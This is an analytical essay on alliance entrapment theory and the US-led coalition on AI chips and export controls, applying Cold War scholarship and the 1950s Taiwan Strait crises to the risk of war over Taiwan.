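# Alliance entrapment and escalation risk in AI coalitions

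## What entrapment means and what AI coalitions commit their members to

Alliance entrapment is the danger that a state's promise to defend a partner will pull the state into a war over interests it hardly shares, after the partner starts or worsens a dispute. Abandonment is the opposite danger, that a partner will fail to give the support a state was counting on. Scholars of international relations have studied both dangers since the early 1980s, at first mostly in relation to Europe in 1914 and NATO.

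Entrapment is now relevant to a newer set of ties, through which the United States and a shifting group of partners coordinate on advanced chips, export controls against China, supply chains for artificial intelligence (AI) and military software. "AI coalition" is a convenient name for these ties, though they have no common charter or single list of members. They are most exposed in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and where TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, has most of its factories. Older alliances offer some guidance on whether these ties make a war over Taiwan more likely or would spread it to more countries. Some of that guidance is reassuring, since alliances also deter attackers and restrain their own members.

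Scholars usually define a security alliance as a formally negotiated, written agreement between sovereign states to coordinate military action in a conflict, a definition that *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type* (Shelton, 2010) adopts from earlier work. Looser cooperation is called alignment, and much of the coalition is, strictly speaking, alignment rather than alliance. States put alliances in writing partly because a written promise is harder to break.

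### The alliance security dilemma

The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) treated the problem in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* as a choice about how firmly to back an ally once the alliance exists, with benefits and drawbacks either way.

| Choice | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, explicit commitment | The ally has less reason to defect. The adversary has more reason to take the guarantee seriously. | The ally may become more intransigent because it expects support. The guarantor loses leverage over it, and may close off both other partners and a compromise with the adversary. |
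| Weak, ambiguous commitment | The guarantor can restrain the ally by hinting that it might stay out, and it keeps its other options open. | The ally may doubt the guarantor and look elsewhere. The adversary may take vagueness for weakness and push harder. |

In the alliance security dilemma, whatever lowers the risk of abandonment tends to raise the risk of entrapment, and the reverse. The dilemma is hard to escape because the ally and the adversary are both watching. Snyder observed that ambiguity gives a state bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit commitment gives it leverage over its opponent. A government therefore has to restrain the ally without alienating it and deter the opponent without provoking it, usually with one set of public statements. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War, saw that Britain's tightening ties with France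 and Russia were provoking Germany. He did little about it because he feared that France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried.

The United States faces the same dilemma over Taiwan. A pledge to defend Taiwan that was clear enough to remove Beijing's doubts would also remove Taipei's, giving Taipei less reason to be cautious.

Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weaker allies can fear both entrapment and abandonment, and fear both more than the stronger ally fears either, because they have little power to prevent or escape what their partner does. This differs from the standard expectation that the stronger ally worries about entrapment and the weaker one about abandonment. Their examples include Japan in the late 1950s, which hosted American bases, had no real say over how Washington used them, and worried that they would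 draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China. Several members of the AI coalition may face a similar situation, which the familiar picture of a small, reckless ally dragging a large, cautious one into war leaves out.

### Entanglement, emboldenment and chain-ganging

Snyder used "entrapment" broadly, for any conflict that an ally draws a state into over interests the state does not share, or shares only in part. Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entrapment from entanglement. Entanglement is the general case, in which a state joins a costly conflict because of its alliance, whether or not the ally behaved badly. Entrapment is the narrower case in which the ally brought on the conflict by taking risks that the alliance never covered. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* limits entrapment to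 cases in which an ally risked conflict because the American commitment emboldened it.

To prove entanglement, a historian need only show that the guarantor would have stayed out of the conflict without the alliance. Entanglement can happen even when the ally is blameless, if the guarantor's leaders fear for their reputation or come to treat the ally's interests as their own. To prove entrapment, the historian must also show that the ally would have been more careful without the guarantee. This is much harder, and RAND reports that scholars have found no American war that meets the test.

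The textbook example of emboldenment is the "blank check" of July 1914, when Germany gave Austria-Hungary unconditional backing to crush Serbia. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* presents this as a pure case of the problem, because Serbia posed no direct threat to Germany and the guarantee removed Austria's reasons for restraint. But Snyder noted that newer historical work suggested Germany had wanted the war. If so, Germany did embolden its ally, but the ally hardly trapped it.

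Chain-ganging, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to be emboldened. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Jack Snyder, not Glenn), took the idea from the theorist Kenneth Waltz. When several great powers of roughly equal strength face each other, each needs its allies to survive in order to survive itself, so a state that goes to war drags its partners in. Waltz's example was again 1914: if France fought, Russia had to fight too, because a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia. A state cannot restrain its ally by threatening to stay out of the war when everyone knows that the ally's collapse would cripple the state too.

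Waltz also described the opposite failure, buck-passing, in which states hang back and hope that others will stop the aggressor, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder asked why Europe made one error before the First World War and the other before the Second. They attributed the difference to leaders' beliefs about military technology. Before 1914, leaders thought that attackers would win quickly, so an ally might fall before its friends had decided what to do. Before 1939, they thought that defenders could hold, so allies could wait. Christensen and Snyder argue that these beliefs shaped policy even though both were wrong.

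The two mechanisms therefore need different remedies. Careful conditions in a treaty can discourage an emboldened ally, but they do little about a chain gang, because the guarantor has to support the ally even when the ally is at fault, since losing it would be too dangerous.

### What each agreement obliges its members to do

The coalition's strongest promises predate its interest in AI by decades. Under Article V of the US–Japan security treaty of 1960, each side declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" after an armed attack on either of them in territory under Japanese administration. Each government decides how to act through its own constitutional procedures. The text does not automatically require either country to fight, but most people expect both to use force, and Washington would find it difficult to do anything else with some 50,000 American troops in Japan.

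Taiwan lies outside the area that Article V covers, so an attack on the island alone does not trigger the treaty's duty to defend. That duty also falls mostly on the United States, since the treaty does not oblige Japan to defend American territory or American forces outside Japan. Under Article VI, Japan provides the United States with bases for Japan's own security and for peace in the Far East. A 1960 exchange of notes requires Washington to consult Tokyo before using those bases for combat operations other than the defence of Japan.

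The US–South Korea treaty of 1953 uses nearly the same formula but makes it mutual. Each party would act, again by its own constitutional processes, to meet an armed attack in the Pacific area on territory under the other's control. Taiwan again falls outside the treaty's scope. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it added an understanding that neither side has to help the other except against an external armed attack. It did so because Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, talked openly of reunifying the peninsula by force, and the Senate did not want to support such an attempt. More generally, according to RAND, Washington has allied with states that it thought might entrap it and has used conditional terms to limit the risk.

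Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States until 1980. After President Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, an American statute that binds only the American government. Under the act, the United States makes defensive arms available to Taiwan and maintains its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. It treats any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter "of grave concern". If a threat arises, the president must promptly inform Congress, and the president and Congress decide on "appropriate action". The act does not require the United States to fight.

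A commitment this vague could keep Taipei careful, as in the lower row of the table above, or it could do the reverse. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that what it calls a "quasi-ally" may wrongly believe that it has American protection, and so neglect its own defences or provoke its enemy. The effect depends on whether the leaders in Taipei overestimate or underestimate what Washington would do, which cannot be determined from the wording of the act.

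Chip export controls impose strict rules on companies, which risk prosecution if they break them, but do not require any government to use force. In October 2022 the United States began broadly restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other leading makers of such machines, tightened their own licensing rules. No treaty joins the three systems, and each government acts under its own export law and could loosen its controls alone. However, the United States also claims authority over some foreign goods that depend on American technology, which leaves its partners with less freedom than their separate laws suggest.

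AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, has two pillars. The first covers nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and Pillar II covers shared work on other military technology, including AI and autonomy. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries operated AI-enabled drones together, retrained the drones' models in flight and exchanged models with one another. Pillar II has no mutual-defence clause. Any duty that Australia or Britain has to act alongside the United States comes from older treaties, ANZUS and NATO. Still, forces that run on each other's software may find it awkward to stay out of each other's operations, a constraint that isn't written into any agreement.

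Of these arrangements, the Pax Silica declaration commits its members to the least. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed it in December 2025. The text, which accompanies Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and investment, and uses soft verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "intend". The signatories acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technology, and they complain of dumping and overcapacity without naming China. The declaration contains nothing about defence or the use of force.

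Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports that 25 parties had signed the declaration by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI. The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan's status is less clear. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts it in the grouping alongside 24 countries and the EU, while the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written when the group was smaller, lists it as a guest. Bean also reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused.

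On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten members went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology from illicit transfer. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on shared definitions and five working groups but, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026), took on no treaty-like obligations or automatic trade bans. India and Singapore have no defence treaty with the United States, and the declaration does not create one.

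It would still be a mistake to treat Pax Silica as only trade policy. In the joint statement that accompanies the first declaration, Japan and the United States call their economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation". At least those two governments, then, see the top and the bottom of the list as parts of one relationship, and a Chinese planner could reasonably see them that way too.

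### Why Taiwan's factories matter, and three ways a crisis could widen

Taiwan, the member whose loss would hurt the coalition most, thus has one of the weakest claims on its defence. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, in 2019. People still cite that figure, but the two organisations' 2024 update put the share at 69 percent for 2022, with South Korea holding the rest, and projected 47 percent for 2032 as plants open in the United States and elsewhere. If the share is falling as projected, Taiwan still has more than half of the capacity today. AI chips probably depend on Taiwan more than advanced chips do on average, because Nvidia and most other designers of AI processors rely on TSMC to make them. TSMC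 has produced chips in Arizona since late 2024, but it introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first.

Christensen and Snyder agreed with Waltz that a small ally should not drag a superpower into war ("chain-ganging"), because the superpower's survival does not depend on the ally. A superpower should accept risks and losses only in proportion to the power at stake, and a small ally adds little power in a contest between two superpowers. But if advanced AI is a main source of national power and Taiwan makes most of the chips behind it, Taiwan's contribution is no longer marginal. The United States would then have a reason to fight for Taiwan that does not come from any statute. The chip factories may also protect Taiwan, because China and the factories' customers need them intact, an idea known as the silicon shield.

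The coalition's ties could cause or widen a war in three ways. The first is preventive war, in which a rival fights early because it expects to be weaker later. China would have this motive if it expected the coalition to weaken it. New alliances rarely provoke such attacks, even though this reasoning suggests they often should, and *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) offers an explanation. In this theory, prospective allies can offer their common enemy concessions that offset what it stands to lose, but such a bargain is possible only if the alliance's power is limited or takes time to build. Allies therefore limit the alliance's strength or build it slowly to avoid provoking an attack. For chips, the warning signs would be a large, sudden shift in power and no concessions to Beijing.

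In the second route, China punishes a single ally or the fighting draws that ally in. Punishment can stop well short of war. For example, Beijing might cut off a partner's trade to pry it away from the others, which political scientists call a wedge strategy. Treaties can also draw an ally into the fighting. If American aircraft fly from Japanese bases to defend Taiwan and China strikes those bases, Article V applies because China has attacked territory under Japanese administration, even though the war began over an island that the treaty does not cover. Japan would be entangled even though no one had relied on a guarantee to act recklessly.

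The third route is through shared systems, which can spread a crisis without any government invoking a treaty. An ally whose radar guides another country's missiles is a target for the country they are fired at, whatever agreements the ally has signed. An automated air-defence network may fire before every member government has agreed that it is at war. An intruder who has secretly entered one member's power grid or telephone network can use that access to slow another member's army. An agreement's legal force is a poor guide to its danger here, because the agreements that connect members' systems are those like Pillar II, which oblige nobody to fight.

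## Do alliances drag states into wars? The US record since 1948

If defence pacts regularly drag states into other people's wars, the US record should show it, because Washington has signed pacts with more than 60 countries since the late 1940s and has averaged about three military confrontations a year. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Michael Beckley (2015) examined all of those confrontations up to 2010 and concluded that entanglement almost never happens. His critics dispute few of his facts but mostly disagree with him about what counts as entanglement, which matters a good deal for Taiwan.

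### Beckley's count

Beckley used a standard list of militarized disputes, meaning any occasion when one state uses, displays or threatens force against another. A naval show of force and a war each count as one dispute. The United States took part in 188 disputes between 1948 and 2010.

*Article Review 52* (Lind, 2016), Jennifer Lind's review of the study, describes how Beckley coded the disputes. In the theory he was testing, an alliance can pull a state into war because the state's reputation is at risk, because its leaders come to adopt an ally's interests, or because the alliance provokes enemies and emboldens friends. Beckley looked for disputes in which these pressures kept American leaders from strictly pursuing the national interest. He did not count a dispute as entanglement if Washington had backed an ally for its own reasons.

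Only 18 disputes showed any sign that alliances had dragged the United States in, and these came from five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. Beckley doubts even these cases, because in each he found some mixture of other motives for American involvement, careful limits on American support, allies who urged restraint, and American threats that kept the conflict from growing.

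Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and another seven in which Washington restrained an ally from attacking or went back on a commitment. Having many allies can help prevent escalation, because they rarely all want the same thing. In 1954 France wanted American air strikes to save its garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. Congressional leaders had told President Dwight Eisenhower to find partners first, but Britain refused to take part, and he let the garrison fall. Beckley lists such offsetting demands, treaty loopholes and shirking among the ways Washington keeps its freedom of action.

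Beckley mainly blames American overreach on what Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", in which American leaders define their interests too broadly, exaggerate foreign threats and underestimate the cost of intervening. In many of the wars the United States fought beside allies, American officials wanted to fight and had to persuade reluctant allies to join.

### How definitions produce the disagreement

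RAND's 2021 review of the research is less reassuring. It covers informal partnerships as well as treaties, and it examines whether these ties contributed to a conflict, even if other causes mattered too.

| Conflict | Beckley | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Not entanglement | Ties contributed |
| Taiwan Strait | 1954 and 1995–96 are possible cases, with mixed evidence | Ties contributed to two conflicts short of war |
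| Vietnam | Possible case, with mixed evidence | Ties contributed |
| Bosnia and Kosovo | Possible cases, with mixed evidence | Not listed |
| Libya, 2011 | Outside the period | Ties contributed |

Libya is missing from Beckley's list only because his data stop in 2010, but he and Lind disagree about Korea. The United States had no treaty with South Korea when the North invaded in 1950, and Beckley treats the American response as a pursuit of national interests. Lind cites what officials wrote at the time. In a National Security Council report, officials warned that failing to act would have gravely handicapped American efforts to "maintain alliances", especially in Western Europe. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, stressed South Korea's importance to the security of Japan, which American forces then occupied. Lind reads these as arguments that the United States had to fight in Korea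 or lose credibility with its friends elsewhere.

Beckley and Lind could both be right about Korea. Once a government decides that the credibility of its alliances is a vital interest, any war it fights to protect that credibility is a war for the national interest. Beckley's test counts only wars that went against the national interest, so it misses this kind of entanglement. Lind prefers to count any pressure to fight that comes from the alliance. By that standard, she would also reconsider the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis. She cites Daryl Press's finding that the Kennedy administration risked war over Cuba mainly because it thought inaction would ruin its credibility over Berlin.

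Beckley and Lind disagree about Vietnam in the same way. American planners argued that the United States had to intervene, and later that it could not withdraw, because Japan and the NATO allies would lose faith in it. Beckley argues that the planners trapped themselves, since the NATO allies wanted the United States to stay out. Lind counts this self-entrapment as entanglement, because without the alliances the planners would not have worried about losing allies' faith.

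Lind has the better argument about cause, because the planners' fear depended on the alliances even if it was mistaken. It is much harder to say that the United States would have stayed out of Vietnam without them, since anti-communism and domestic politics also pushed it toward war. The evidence probably supports nothing stronger than RAND's word "contributed". Beckley's point about what the allies wanted still matters for policy, because if officials go to war to impress allies who would rather they did not, those allies can at least tell them so. Lind sees the same pattern over Taiwan today. Many in Washington argue that American credibility in Asia would not survive a failure to defend the island, while the Asian allies whose confidence is supposedly at stake dread such a war.

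RAND knows of no American war that qualifies as entrapment in the narrow sense, and none of Lind's additional cases involves a reckless ally either.

### What a list of disputes leaves out

A list of American disputes omits wars that alliances prevented and wars that allies fought without American forces, such as Britain's 1982 war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. The United States gave Britain supplies and intelligence but did not fight, and the North Atlantic Treaty did not cover the islands. Beckley admits that these omissions bias his sample. The bias works against his own conclusion, since both kinds of missing case would count as evidence that alliances are safer than they look.

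A different problem biases the count in his favour. As Lind notes, he examined the 18 suspicious disputes more closely than the other 170. Nobody could have traced the decisions behind all 188, but the Korean documents suggest that a closer look would turn up more entanglement, so the count of 18 is best taken as a minimum.

The eighteen disputes are only about a tenth of the 188, but they include the Vietnam War. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, remarked that a robust finding "except for Vietnam" has "a pretty big exception". Drezner nonetheless accepted Beckley's broader point that alliances are not the reason for American overcommitment, while Lind is harsher. If one adds Korea, Berlin and Cuba, the exceptions include the worst American wars of the Cold War and the crises that came closest to nuclear war.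 A count of disputes measures frequency but is a poor guide to expected harm, which for a war with China would depend mostly on how bad the war was.

### Partners without treaties

Beckley's study is about formal alliances, but none of its five episodes began with an attack on a country that had a defence treaty with the United States. The United States signed its treaty with Taiwan three months into the 1954 crisis, and by 1995 that treaty had been over for 15 years. A protocol to the Southeast Asian defence treaty extended protection to South Vietnam, but South Vietnam never joined the treaty. Bosnia and Kosovo were outside NATO.

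The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reconsidering the U.S. Record on Its Alliances* (2021) draws a similar conclusion from *Shields of the Republic*, Mira Rapp-Hooper's history of American alliances. The United States has become entangled in many conflicts since 1945, but it fought almost all of them alongside countries that were not treaty allies. Informal partners have been more likely than treaty allies to entangle it, and the institute names Saudi Arabia and Israel as examples.

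The 1995–96 crisis shows how an informal tie can do this. In June 1995 Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, visited Cornell, his old university, after Congress pressed the Clinton administration to give him a visa. Beijing saw the trip as a step towards independence. It fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer and again in March 1996, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. Washington responded by sending two aircraft carrier groups. There was no fighting, and Lee won the election.

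No treaty required the United States to send the carriers. Of Beckley's five episodes, this crisis comes closest to entrapment, since Lee took a political risk that he might have avoided without friends in Washington. But those friends had helped him take it, so Taipei does not seem to have tricked a cautious superpower. The carriers may also have kept the crisis from getting worse, in which case US ties to Taiwan helped both to cause the danger and to contain it.

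Informal partners have caused more trouble than allies, perhaps because treaties give Washington more control over its allies and clearly limit what it has promised. Another possibility is that treaties deter attackers, so wars break out where no treaty applies, and Washington then decides that the outcome matters, as it did in Korea. These explanations lead to opposite advice. Armbruster and Friedman (2022), in *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?*, count 51 countries that the United States must defend by treaty, plus "quasi-allies" that it supports without one, and they want fewer quasi-allies. Someone more concerned with deterrence would instead make the vague commitments firm. Neither course is safe for Taiwan, because withdrawing support could invite an attack and a formal treaty could provoke one.

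Georgia was a quasi-ally of this sort in 2008. The book *Explaining Foreign Policy* notes that it was among the ten largest recipients of American economic aid and had a comprehensive American military training programme. Washington was also pressing sceptical Europeans to consider Georgia for NATO membership. On 8 August Georgian forces began an operation against Tskhinvali, in the disputed region of South Ossetia. Russian troops crossed the border and, according to Allison's *Russia resurgent?*, went on to occupy many other parts of Georgia. The United States did not join the fighting.

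War on the Rocks uses the scholar Barry Posen's phrase "reckless driving" to describe Georgia's behaviour before the war, and warns that NATO membership would make such behaviour more dangerous. Vladimir Putin went further and claimed that Washington had deliberately provoked the conflict. Neither accusation establishes what Georgia's leaders expected the United States to do. If they counted on a rescue, American support emboldened them but did not entrap the United States, which stayed out of the war while Georgia suffered the consequences. The prospect of NATO membership may also have provoked Moscow, a danger that would exist even if Georgia had behaved carefully.

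A study that measures only whether the United States went to war would count Georgia as a success, even though a war took place there. In *The August War, Ten Years On*, Kofman (2018) dates the return of great-power politics to that war. A similar misjudgement in Taipei could start a war even if Washington then decided not to fight.

### Conditional and unconditional pacts

The American cases are too few to settle much, so political scientists have also compared alliances across all states and nearly two centuries. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that defensive pacts made attacks less likely between 1816 and 1944. In *Unpacking Alliances*, Benson (2011) extended the data to 2000, and the effect disappeared. A few agreements, particularly from the end of the Crimean War and around the Second World War, accounted for much of the earlier result. Benson suspected that the category of defensive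 pacts was too broad, and reclassified alliances by their aim and by what obliges members to fight.

The risk varied with the type of pact. In a given year, a state without a pact had a 0.63 percent chance that a particular rival would start a militarized dispute with it. For a state with a conditional deterrent pact, under which allies help only if an outsider attacks, the chance was 0.52 percent, or 18 percent lower. For small states backed by a great power, the risk of a violent dispute was 39 percent lower.

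Deterrent pacts that allow members to strike first were associated with a 25 percent higher chance of a dispute. Benson suggests that states may sign such pacts when they already expect a war, or that the threat of a first strike may tempt the enemy to act even sooner. The most dangerous pacts were unconditional ones for forcing change on others, such as the 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy. A state backed by such a pact was 249 percent more likely to start a dispute.

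American treaties often fit none of these types. In the 1954 treaty with Taiwan, each side promised to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which Benson reads as a promise to "maybe intervene". The treaties with Japan and South Korea contain similar clauses. Across all countries, pacts of this kind had no clear effect on the overall number of disputes, though small states that held them faced fewer non-violent ones. The clause that protects Washington from entrapment may therefore weaken deterrence, consistent with Glenn Snyder's dilemma. But commitments depend on more than treaty wording, and the tens of thousands of American troops in Japan and South Korea probably do more to deter Beijing and Pyongyang than the clause does to reassure them.

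*Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) tested whether pacts embolden the states that hold them. Earlier work by Jesse Johnson and Leeds had found no such effect, but it had grouped conditional and unconditional pacts together. *Ally provocateur* separated them and focused on "revisionist" states, those that had publicly demanded a change in territory, regime or policy from a rival. With each pair of states counted once a year, revisionists with an unconditional deterrent pact started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases (69 percent), compared with 1,505 of 3,067 cases (49 percent) for revisionists without one.

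The gap narrows but remains when the analysis controls for power, geography, democracy and shared interests. In the full model, an unconditional pact nearly doubled the odds that a revisionist state would start a dispute. A conditional pact left those odds about the same, but it was associated with odds roughly a third lower among states that had made no revisionist demands. These results give some support to the usual advice to write conditions into treaties, though conditions seem to help least with the allies that most need restraining.

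A state's aims also matter far more than the terms of its alliance. Contented states with an unconditional pact started disputes in only 21 of 10,294 cases. Some of this contrast may be an artefact, since a state that publicly makes demands of a rival is often already in a quarrel. Even so, a guarantor worried about entrapment should probably consider its ally's aims before the terms of the treaty.

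RAND accepts that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts, but it warns that an American commitment could still lead a particular ally to take risks. Washington has tried to use military and economic aid to restrain partners, with mixed success. Public opinion may also make an escape clause hard to use. Banka (2025), in *Dangerous allies?*, describes a study in which Americans learned that South Korea had started a crisis. Their support for helping South Korea fell somewhat, but only for certain operations, such as cruise missile strikes, and most still wanted to defend it.

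### Junior allies and a rival as strong as China

Beckley's evidence comes from the United States, the strongest member of every alliance he studied. It could write loopholes into its treaties and choose which of its allies' quarrels to join, while a junior ally has fewer choices. Beckley's finding that American officials often pushed reluctant allies into wars is reassuring to anyone who fears that small states manipulate Washington, but to those small states it looks more like evidence that Washington entangles them. Lind notes that the Japanese feared this throughout the Cold War and that many Australians now worry about it too.

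Junior allies do have some ability to stay out of a senior ally's wars, however. Japan stayed out of America's wars and contributed far less to the alliance than Washington wanted. Lind takes this as support for Beckley's idea that states can protect their freedom of action. It is less clear that Japan could stay out of a war that American aircraft were fighting from bases in Japan.

Small allies are also usually less reckless than their critics fear. Banka examined Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which commentators often accuse of provoking Russia while relying on NATO's protection, and found that they tried to avoid escalation in moments of tension. They have reason to be careful because they would suffer first in any war with a much stronger neighbour, and the same is true of Taiwan. Still, Banka thinks the United States may now be more likely to become entangled in the Baltic because it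 has taken on more of the region's defence than it planned. Beckley told Banka that the riskiest allies are those "strong enough to get in trouble" but too weak to finish a war without American help. Taiwan fits that description well, particularly since declaring independence would require no military strength.

It is harder to judge how far the record applies to a rival like China. Most of Beckley's evidence comes from the Cold War, when two superpowers dominated and, in theory, neither needed any one ally enough to follow it into a war. Lind cites David Edelstein and Joshua Itzkowitz Shifrinson, who argued in 2015, when the United States had no equal, that entrapment could have become more common even if it was rare during the Cold War. China's rise since then could be restoring Cold War conditions. On this theory, that should lower the risk, unless Taiwan's chip factories make the island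 too valuable for a superpower to lose.

Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more worried. In *Legacy or Liability?*, an audit of seven alliances for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, they argue that declining American power could increase entanglement in two ways. Bolder adversaries would create more crises, and US leaders anxious about their country's standing would take more risks in each crisis to show resolve. This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but the record since 1948 can't refute it, because the United States has not fought a full-scale war against a nuclear-armed great power in that time. They add that even a small chance of such a war deserves serious attention because the consequences would be so severe.

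The audit's ratings vary widely between allies. It rates Australia as the least likely of the American allies in the Indo-Pacific to entangle the United States, and Japan's risk as low too. The Philippines could draw the United States into a clash in the South China Sea. The alliance with South Korea could lead to war with North Korea, and that could lead to war with China. The audit describes its assessments of what each ally contributes as subjective. Risks can also change quickly. The audit came out in October 2025, a month before a remark about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister set off a serious dispute with Beijing.

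The audit also measures only the danger that allies pose to the United States, not the danger that the United States poses to them. It omits Taiwan because the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. That limit is reasonable for a study of treaty allies, but the American record suggests that most of the trouble has come from partners without treaties.

Chivvis and colleagues fear that Washington, in trying to win over allies such as Japan and South Korea to its China strategy, will offer them more military protection than its own interests justify. This is the audit's most useful warning for the AI coalition, because Washington needs both countries to move chip production away from China and keep advanced technology out of Chinese hands, and both governments are wary of antagonising Beijing. An agreement about chips could therefore deepen a US commitment to fight without any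 change to a defence treaty.

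## How the United States restrained Taipei in the 1950s

Chiang Kai-shek lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, moved his Nationalist government to Taiwan and hoped to retake the mainland. He needed American help to do so, and officials in the Eisenhower administration worried that he would start a war the United States would have to fight. The crises of 1954–55 and 1958 are therefore a good test of whether a patron can restrain an ally that wants to fight. Washington kept Chiang from attacking the mainland, but it failed to get him to withdraw from a few small islands, and in 1958 it was ready to use nuclear weapons to defend them.

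Quemoy and Matsu lie a few miles off the Chinese coast, and the Tachens are about 200 miles north of Taiwan. Chiang's troops held all these islands after 1949. Washington at first seemed to encourage his ambitions. *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy*, a January 1953 telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, told Chiang that the Seventh Fleet would stop shielding the mainland from him but would keep protecting Taiwan. Office of the Historian records show that later that year his government promised to consult Washington before any major offensive.

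On 3 September 1954 Communist artillery heavily shelled Quemoy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had already warned publicly that an attack on the islands might bring in American forces, and the fleet had made a show of strength off the Tachens. *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)* pointed out that Beijing had attacked anyway.

### A treaty for Taiwan and a veto over force

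Chiang wanted a defence treaty, but the one Washington gave him did not cover all the territory he held. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, Dulles and Eisenhower settled in October 1954 on a treaty for Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and planned to have the United Nations deal with Quemoy and the other offshore islands. The two governments signed the treaty on 2 December, and both had to agree before it could cover more territory.

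The United States made no treaty promise to help Chiang hold the islands, which should have given him a reason to withdraw. But Washington wanted him to stay. McConaughy's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Office of Chinese Affairs* records Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary for the region, telling Chiang that October that the United States "greatly desires" him to keep them. Chiang kept his garrisons there.

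The real restraint on Taipei was in an exchange of notes on 10 December. Dulles sent the American ambassador the draft that both sides had accepted in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*. Neither government would use force from territory that Chiang controlled without the other's agreement, except in an emergency that was clearly self-defence. This included the offshore islands, so the American veto covered more territory than the American guarantee, which applied only to Taiwan and the Pescadores. The notes also required both governments to agree before either moved jointly built forces off Taiwan in numbers that would seriously weaken its defences.

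Chiang could not have invaded the mainland alone, so the fact that he never did is weak evidence that the notes worked. The airfields Beijing was building opposite Taiwan are a better test, because he had the aircraft to attack them. In April 1955 his government asked the United States for approval to bomb them and to blockade the coast. The admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet liked the idea of a blockade but thought the bombing foolish, because the fields were little more than bare runways.

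Washington refused to approve the bombing, and Dulles explained why in May in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Embassy*. He argued that Beijing's hostile intent was already known when Washington and Taipei exchanged notes, and that its growing capabilities gave Taipei no right to strike first. If growing capabilities justified an attack, Beijing could use the same argument about Chiang's air force and navy. Bombing the new airfields without American consent would break the agreement unless aircraft based there attacked Nationalist territory. Washington was refusing to let an ally start a preventive war, and Chiang had already promised to respect that refusal. He could have bombed the airfields without permission but asked for it anyway, which is probably the best evidence that the notes constrained him.

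### A secret pledge to defend Quemoy and Matsu

By January 1955 the Tachens were under pressure, and Chiang's foreign minister, George Yeh, admitted to Dulles that Nationalist forces could not hold any of the offshore islands without help. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, January 19, 1955, 12:45 p.m* (1955) also records Yeh insisting that the problem was not purely military. Washington wanted Chiang to evacuate the Tachens, and in return he wanted a public American promise to defend Quemoy and Matsu, partly to quiet opposition in his own party.

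The Formosa Resolution, which Congress passed in January 1955 with only three votes against it in each chamber, let President Eisenhower use force to protect Taiwan and the Pescadores. He could also protect "related positions and territories" in friendly hands if he judged this necessary to defend Taiwan and the Pescadores. The resolution did not name Quemoy, Matsu or the other offshore islands, so whether it covered them depended on Eisenhower's judgment at the time.

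Washington went much further in private. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955-1957, China, Volume II* (1986) includes a top-secret message of 31 January in which Washington told Chiang that Eisenhower would help defend Quemoy and Matsu if he judged an attack on them to be preparation for an attack on Taiwan. For the time being, he would treat any attack that seriously threatened the loss of the islands as such preparation. Washington described the commitment as a unilateral American decision that it could later change, and told Chiang to keep it secret.

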